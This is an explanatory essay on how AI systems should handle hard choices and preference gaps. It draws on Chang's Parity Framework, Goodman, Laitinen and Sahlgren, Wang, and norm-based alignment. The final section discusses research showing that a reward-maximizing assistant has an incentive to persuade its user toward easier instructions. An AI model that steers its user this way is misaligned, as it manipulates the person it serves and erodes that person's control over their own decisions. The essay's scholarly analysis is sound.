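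Handing the choice back keeps the decision with Omar, but it can interrupt him often. An assistant that made 200 decisions a day for him and found 5% of them hard would interrupt him ten times a day. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would defeat its purpose and be dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues show that if each message carries a penalty, a robot that is certain what the person wants never defers, even if the person makes no mistakes. They advise people who want to stay in charge not to penalize the robot for asking.

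People can reduce the number of questions by choosing a rule in advance. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Sharing livers more widely gives patients in different regions more equal access, but makes transport longer and riskier. The researchers simulated hundreds of rules, discarded those that another rule beat on every measure, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once policymakers choose a rule, it ranks the candidates for each liver without further deliberation.

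### Commit or drift

In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes designing AI systems to hand hard choices to people. In her Parity Framework, a machine comparing two options can choose the first, choose the second, recommend a coin toss if they are exactly equal, or report that the choice is hard and leave it to people.

People can then *commit* to an option or *drift* into it. They commit by dedicating themselves to something about the option, such as the work it offers, and Chang thinks this gives them a new reason to choose it. People who drift choose the option for its merits but without committing to it.

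Her example is a hiring committee. Arun is very productive but not much of a team player, while Bing is less productive but creative and good to work with. The machine reports that the two are on a par. If the committee commits to productivity, the machine gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and applies the new weight to later candidates. If the committee drifts into hiring Arun, the machine records the choice but still treats the comparison as hard.

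A commitment made in one choice can settle later ones. Suppose Omar's weight on work may be anything from a third to two thirds, and A beats B whenever work counts for more than half. If Omar commits to work, the assistant can discard every weighting at or below half. Later it compares a job that scores 8 for work and 0 for family with a home life that scores 0 for work and 7 for family. These two were unranked before the commitment, but the job now wins on every remaining weighting, so the assistant doesn't have to ask Omar.

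Chang insists that people must actually make the commitment. Even a perfect prediction of what they would commit to isn't enough, because in her view a commitment creates value only when someone makes it. Someone who doubts this can still agree that Omar doesn't yet prefer A just because he would after a week's thought. A defender of Russell could ask what Omar loses if the assistant skips the week and books A. In *Ruth Chang*, an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she compares such an assistant to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Even if none of the choices is bad, the child gives up some agency.

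Beyond handling hard choices, Chang's framework requires machines to work with judgments of value, such as "Arun is productive", rather than stand-ins for them. Amazon once built a hiring system that used such a stand-in, similarity to the company's past successful hires. Most of those hires were men, so the system marked down applications that mentioned things like a women's chess club. Chang also wants separate small systems for situations where different values matter, so that a factory and a university wouldn't use the same hiring model.

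Chang accepts that all this would be slow and would rule out full autonomy. She thinks AI is less suitable for fields that contain more hard choices. She also doubts that uniform decisions are always an improvement. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein treat unwanted variation in judgment, for example in foster care placements, as noise. Chang replies that some of this variation may come from cases where two homes are on a par and either placement is legitimate.

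### A limit on what AI can decide?

Goodman had already used Chang's theory of hard choices to argue for a stricter conclusion, that there are choices AI "cannot, and should not, resolve". He makes the familiar point that a single number can't represent a preference gap. He also argues that Russell's approach fails because behaviour can't reveal a preference that the person hasn't formed. But once Omar has committed to work, his later choices can reveal that commitment. So it seems a machine can still learn what someone wants, but only after the person has formed the preference.

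Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should treat women and men fairly. One condition of fairness is that a score should mean the same for both sexes, so that among candidates who score 70%, 70% of the women and 70% of the men turn out to be good. Another is that good candidates of either sex should receive the same average score. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that conditions like these generally can't all hold at once. Goodman concludes that the definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one.

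The proof shows that designers have to give something up, but one definition could still be better overall, just as a painful choice between two jobs can have a right answer. Goodman has a stronger case for saying that somebody must choose a definition before the algorithm can run, and that people should take responsibility for that choice.

Laitinen and Sahlgren agree that robots can't make the commitments Chang describes, but they doubt that people can easily make them on a robot's behalf. Designers can program a robot always to prefer one option, but then it no longer recognizes the choice as hard. Designers may also lack the authority to commit for others, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. A delivery robot could stop and phone its user, but this limits its autonomy.

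They add that a commitment can create new hard choices, but an assistant that only discards weightings never makes a ranked pair unranked. Suppose Omar has committed to work and the assistant then compares A with a better home life, which scores 12 for family. A wins only if work counts for more than about 55%, so the remaining weightings disagree, but this pair was already unranked before the commitment.

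An assistant that shifts the whole range of weights can make two options unranked that the person could rank before. Chang's description of a machine raising a weight sounds more like this kind of shift. Suppose work may now count for anything from a half to five sixths. A home life that scores 11 for family used to beat a job that scores 5 for work on every weighting, but now the two are unranked.

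Wang instead criticizes Chang and Goodman for not explaining why a machine has to recognize hard choices at all. Ordinary software has long made decisions without this ability, and people have been fairly content with the results. Wang thinks the lack of it matters more for AI because AI's tasks are more general and people supervise it less closely.

### Should the AI settle it?

Wang then asks whether an AI should resolve hard choices itself when neither a human decision nor a coin toss is suitable. For Wang, resolving a choice means coming to prefer one option through deliberation. Sartre's student would do this if he reached a decision by deliberating and became a different person in the process. Tossing a coin or using fixed weights selects an option without resolving the choice in this sense.

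According to Wang, no known AI system can revise its own objectives in this way. Some systems do modify their reward functions, but they follow learning rules that people designed for their own purposes. If a system could go beyond those rules, its goals might diverge from ours and become harder to explain. People may also want to keep some decisions about values for themselves.

There are two main reasons for an AI to resolve hard choices itself. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a human to make them and matter too much to be left to a coin toss. A coin toss also breaks the connection between what an agent aims at and what it does, so if we ever wanted to hold an AI responsible for its hard choices, it would have to resolve them. Wang notes that most philosophers seem sceptical about holding AI responsible, and doesn't reach a verdict.

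A simpler objection to the proposal for a personal assistant is that Omar would still have no preference even if his assistant deliberated and came to prefer A. The proposal makes more sense for a car that has to divide risk among strangers, though people can choose at least some of the rules for that in advance.

### Do norms escape the problem?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to align AI systems with norms suited to their social roles instead of with preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. For narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, they think people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, so a single reward function can be good enough. An assistant that helps someone in every part of life also needs norms for cases where that person's preferences are incomplete or change over time.

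Human professions have norms like this. A doctor whose patient is torn between two treatments can explain both and let the patient decide, without ranking the patient's possible futures. A norm for AI assistants might forbid them to make a large change in someone's life without asking. It would stop an assistant from moving Omar from B to A without asking him, and the assistant could follow it without judging which is better.

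Wang objects that this solution is "blocked", because role norms can themselves lead to hard choices. They surely can, since an assistant should both save people trouble and leave important decisions to them, and no formula determines how many interruptions this justifies. Chang similarly argues that applying a principle takes further judgments of value. To apply "Keep your promises", for example, you have to judge when the downsides of keeping a promise are a good enough excuse to break it.

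Norms can help even if they leave some cases open, because an assistant can know what to do without a ranking of every future. Where two norms conflict and neither is better, people can still settle on one, just as a legislature can set the voting age at 18 without showing that 18 is better than 17 or 19. A shared norm that assistants ask people what they want also needn't make lives more alike, since people can give different answers.

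A norm against steering people would be more reliable if the assistant had nothing to gain by breaking it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an assistant that maximizes its total reward has an incentive to persuade its user to give it easier instructions. Omar would be especially easy to persuade, because neither career goes against his preferences. The researchers suggest giving the assistant preference gaps of its own. It could rank all the ways of carrying out a series of instructions, but it would have no preference between one series and another, so it would have no reason to talk Omar into the career that is easier to arrange. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to build such an assistant at scale.
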